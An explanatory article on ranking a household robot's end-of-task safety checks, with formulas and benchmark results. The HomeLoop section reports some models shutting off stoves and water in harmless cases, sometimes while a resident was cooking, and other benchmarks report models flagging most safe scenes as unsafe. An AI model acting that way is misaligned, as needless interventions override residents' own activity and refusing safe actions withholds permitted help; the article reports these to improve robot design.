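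All five checks take 75 seconds. If the robot has only 45, it can check the hob, the drawer, the taps and the floor, but not the iron, which in this example is on. If it has 40, it would do better to skip the drawer and check the hob, the taps and the floor, which take exactly 40 seconds. If it followed the order strictly, it would check the hob, the drawer and the taps, leaving 15 seconds, too few for the floor, and the total of p × s × d would be lower. Ten checks have only 1,024 possible combinations, so the robot can easily compare them all.

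A fixed budget can also leave the same item unchecked after every chore. To prevent this, the robot should raise an item's p the longer it goes unchecked. If there is a 2% chance per chore that someone leaves the iron on, and nobody else turns it off, the chance that it is on reaches about 18% after ten chores. The iron's score is then 0.55, second only to the hob's.

### Travel and shared views

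Each score uses a fixed time for its check, but a robot's travel time depends on where it is. If the robot's charger is next to the ironing board, checking the iron on the way back might take only five seconds, which would raise the iron's score from 0.06 to 0.36.

*Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for a robot that looks for lost objects. The robot scores each possible view by how much of the likely area it would show, divided by the effort of travelling there and looking. It recalculates the scores from its new position after every look. A robot doing safety checks could likewise add up p × s × d for everything it can see from one spot, so that a single view of the hob, the drawer and the counter counts as one stop.

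Connected devices can greatly reduce the resources a check requires. In HomeLoop, ElMallah and colleagues assign one unit to reading a device, five to sending the robot to another room and six to scanning that room. By this measure, checking the iron through a smart plug would take about a tenth as many units as sending the robot to look.

### The cost of acting too readily

Turning off a tap is riskier than looking at it, which rarely does any harm. Sima and colleagues' robot completed 63.3% of 90 test tasks without their memory system, and 60.0%, or three fewer tasks, with the early instructions that made it turn off taps too soon. After the system had refined its timing on 60 other tasks, the robot completed 64.4%.

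Even at the end of the task, a resident may still be using the tap or the hob. In HomeLoop, the 42 failed episodes with a forbidden action compare with only 16 that lacked a required intervention. The table shows how often each model shut off the stove or the water after an alarm:

| Model | Intervened in 6 real emergencies | Intervened in 8 harmless or false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 |
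| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini issued 39 of their 40 shut-off commands before taking any images. When a resident was cooking, Astra switched off the stove within 0.6 seconds and identified the resident about 15 seconds later. Astra had time to look first, since even the overheating pan takes 170 seconds to catch fire. But looking first isn't always enough, as Claude and Qwen took an image before every shut-off and still intervened in most of the harmless cases.

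Gemma made the opposite mistake. It rarely interfered, but it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off the water during a real leak. But in seven of eight additional homes, it did interfere, switching off the stove while a resident was cooking.

ElMallah and colleagues also showed the models what each action cost. Astra then passed 10 tasks instead of 12. In one task, it left the laundry in the dryer and described telling the resident as "the best inexpensive option". There was only one run per task, but the result suggests that a time budget should apply to the inspection and not to fixing what the robot finds.

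The source of each check can help the robot decide whether to act without asking. If the trace shows that the robot lit the burner, and nobody else is using it, the robot can turn it off. If the robot found the hazard only through the checklist, as with the iron, somebody else may have a reason for leaving things that way, so the robot should normally ask first.

### False alarms in other tests

Tests of smart-home monitoring show that it is hard to find most hazards without raising many false alarms. In *SmartBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 91.0% of abnormal sequences of device events but also flagged 78.2% of normal ones. GPT-5 flagged 22.2% of the normal sequences but missed more than half of the abnormal ones.

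GPT-5 did better with snapshots of a home at a single moment, which are closer to an end-of-task check. It recognised 68.9% of the abnormal snapshots and flagged 5.5% of the normal ones. About 93% of its alarms were correct, partly because half of the snapshots in the benchmark are abnormal. If one chore in 20 left something abnormal, about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

Models can also judge danger by how an object looks rather than by the actual risk. *WAtcher* (2026) tested ten models on whether a robot's planned movement was safe. Some questions showed the same knife cut with a person's hand either in the way or out of it. Eight models detected every dangerous cut, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged 14%. Seven of the ten models missed all seven cases of a less obvious danger, a mug hitting a rack. For an end-of-task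 check, "Is the knife in the drawer?" is therefore probably a better question than "Is this knife dangerous?"

### Items the robot can't confirm

Robots often fail to get an answer at all. *PAIR* (2026) tested two learned robot policies, each in three versions, on household tasks that included 73 status checks. A check counted as complete if the device's display stayed in view long enough or the robot read the status through the device's software. The policies completed only 14% to 27% of the checks. A robot should treat an item as unknown if it got no answer or had no time to check. It then has four options.

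The value of a second look depends on what the robot could see the first time. When a robot doesn't find an object in a place, Wang and colleagues lower the estimated chance that the object is there only to the extent that the robot could see the place. Suppose there is a 10% chance of water on the floor, and a robot with a full view would detect it 60% of the time. If the robot sees the whole floor and finds no water, the chance falls to 4.3%. If it sees only half the floor and finds none, and the water is equally likely to be in either half, the chance falls only to 7.2%. In their simulated homes, treating every surface as fully seen reduced the search success rate from 58.7% to 52.0%.

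Once the robot has seen the whole floor clearly, the score for checking the floor again falls from 0.12 to 0.05. That is below the iron's 0.06, so the robot should check the iron before it checks the floor again.

If the robot can't tell whether an object is safe, it can put the object in a safe state. For example, it can turn a tap's handle to "off" again, which does no harm if the tap was already off. Tsai and colleagues suggest rewashing a cloth that may still have paint on it, or using one known to be clean. Repeating an action only works if doing so is harmless, because pressing a power button again, for instance, could turn on an appliance that was off.

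**Tell a person.** *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares the expected costs of acting and asking after a robot has failed at something. If p is the chance that the robot has correctly identified the cause, the costs in its worked example are:

cost of acting = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking has a lower expected loss than acting if p is below about 59%. At 40%, the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting, while at 80% it is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. A household robot would need its own loss values, and p should come from its measured accuracy on similar problems, since its stated confidence may not predict its mistakes.

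The robot also has to ask for help, and recognising a danger doesn't guarantee that it will. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B had to cut fruit near a person's hand. Both recognised the danger in all 100 episodes, but neither asked the person to move the hand before cutting. It is safer for the software to send the message automatically whenever a serious check remains unresolved.

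A robot shouldn't interrupt people repeatedly about minor items. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies a penalty for interrupting that is high just after a question and falls steadily over time. A robot could use this rule to group an open cupboard and an open drawer into one message, but it should report a lit burner immediately.

*NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation system that can close a task without knowing its outcome, but keeps the outcome in memory as "unresolved". For a household robot, an unresolved item should also restrict what it does next. For example, it shouldn't carry hot soup across a floor that may be wet. Leaving an item unresolved is reasonable for a drawer or a possible puddle that the robot can avoid, but the robot shouldn't start folding laundry while the burner may still be on.

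### Learning from missed hazards

The main sign that the derived checks are failing is that the checklist or a resident keeps finding hazards the robot caused. Another is that inspections often contradict the trace, for example when the robot finds a running tap that it had recorded as off.

The checklist is failing if residents keep finding hazards it doesn't cover, or if they ignore its warnings. *HomeGuard* measures a model's "oversafety rate", the share of safe scenes it flags as unsafe, and a robot's designer could track the same rate in real homes. A question that has never led to a hazard being found may still be useful, because even if 100 inspections find no iron left on, the true chance could still be as high as 3%.

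The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how much both miss. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

total hazards ≈ (found by derived checks × found by checklist) / found by both

In the pasta example, this gives 5 × 5 / 3, or about 8.3, which is close to the true total of eight. A real estimate would need data from many chores. It would also be too low if both lists tended to miss the same hazards, because the method assumes that they miss hazards independently.

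When someone discovers a missed hazard, the right correction depends on why the robot missed it:

| Why the robot missed the hazard | What to change |
|---|---|
| Its action had an effect that the action model doesn't contain | Add the effect to the model |
| The trace contained the effect, but no hazard rule matched it | Add a hazard rule |
| The robot didn't cause the hazard, and no question covered it | Add a checklist question |
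| A check covered the hazard, but the robot answered it wrongly | Improve the view or the evidence it requires |
| The robot ran out of time | Correct the chance or severity in the ranking |

*Fail2Progress* (2025) automates part of this diagnosis. The robot predicts how objects will be arranged after each action and compares the prediction with what it sees. If they differ, it stores the failure and repeats the action in a simulation of the same scene. If the simulated result matches the real one, the robot treats its prediction as wrong and corrects its model of the action's effects. The method can't explain a splash if the simulator doesn't reproduce splashes.

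The memory system of Sima and colleagues can't learn from a hazard its rules don't cover, so a resident or a sensor has to report it.

Suppose a resident finds the water under the toaster. It is better for the designer to add an effect to the action "cook the pasta" than to add a checklist question about toasters, because a kettle in the same place would have the same problem. The new effect is that the counter under any object near the hob may become wet. Jewett and colleagues call this a quantified effect, because it applies to every object that meets a condition. Pots don't always boil over, so the robot should record the effect as unknown, which is enough to trigger a hazard rule about water under electrical appliances. The next time the robot cooks pasta, it will have an eleventh check, "Is it dry under the toaster?" In a kitchen with a kettle by the hob, it will also check under the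 kettle.
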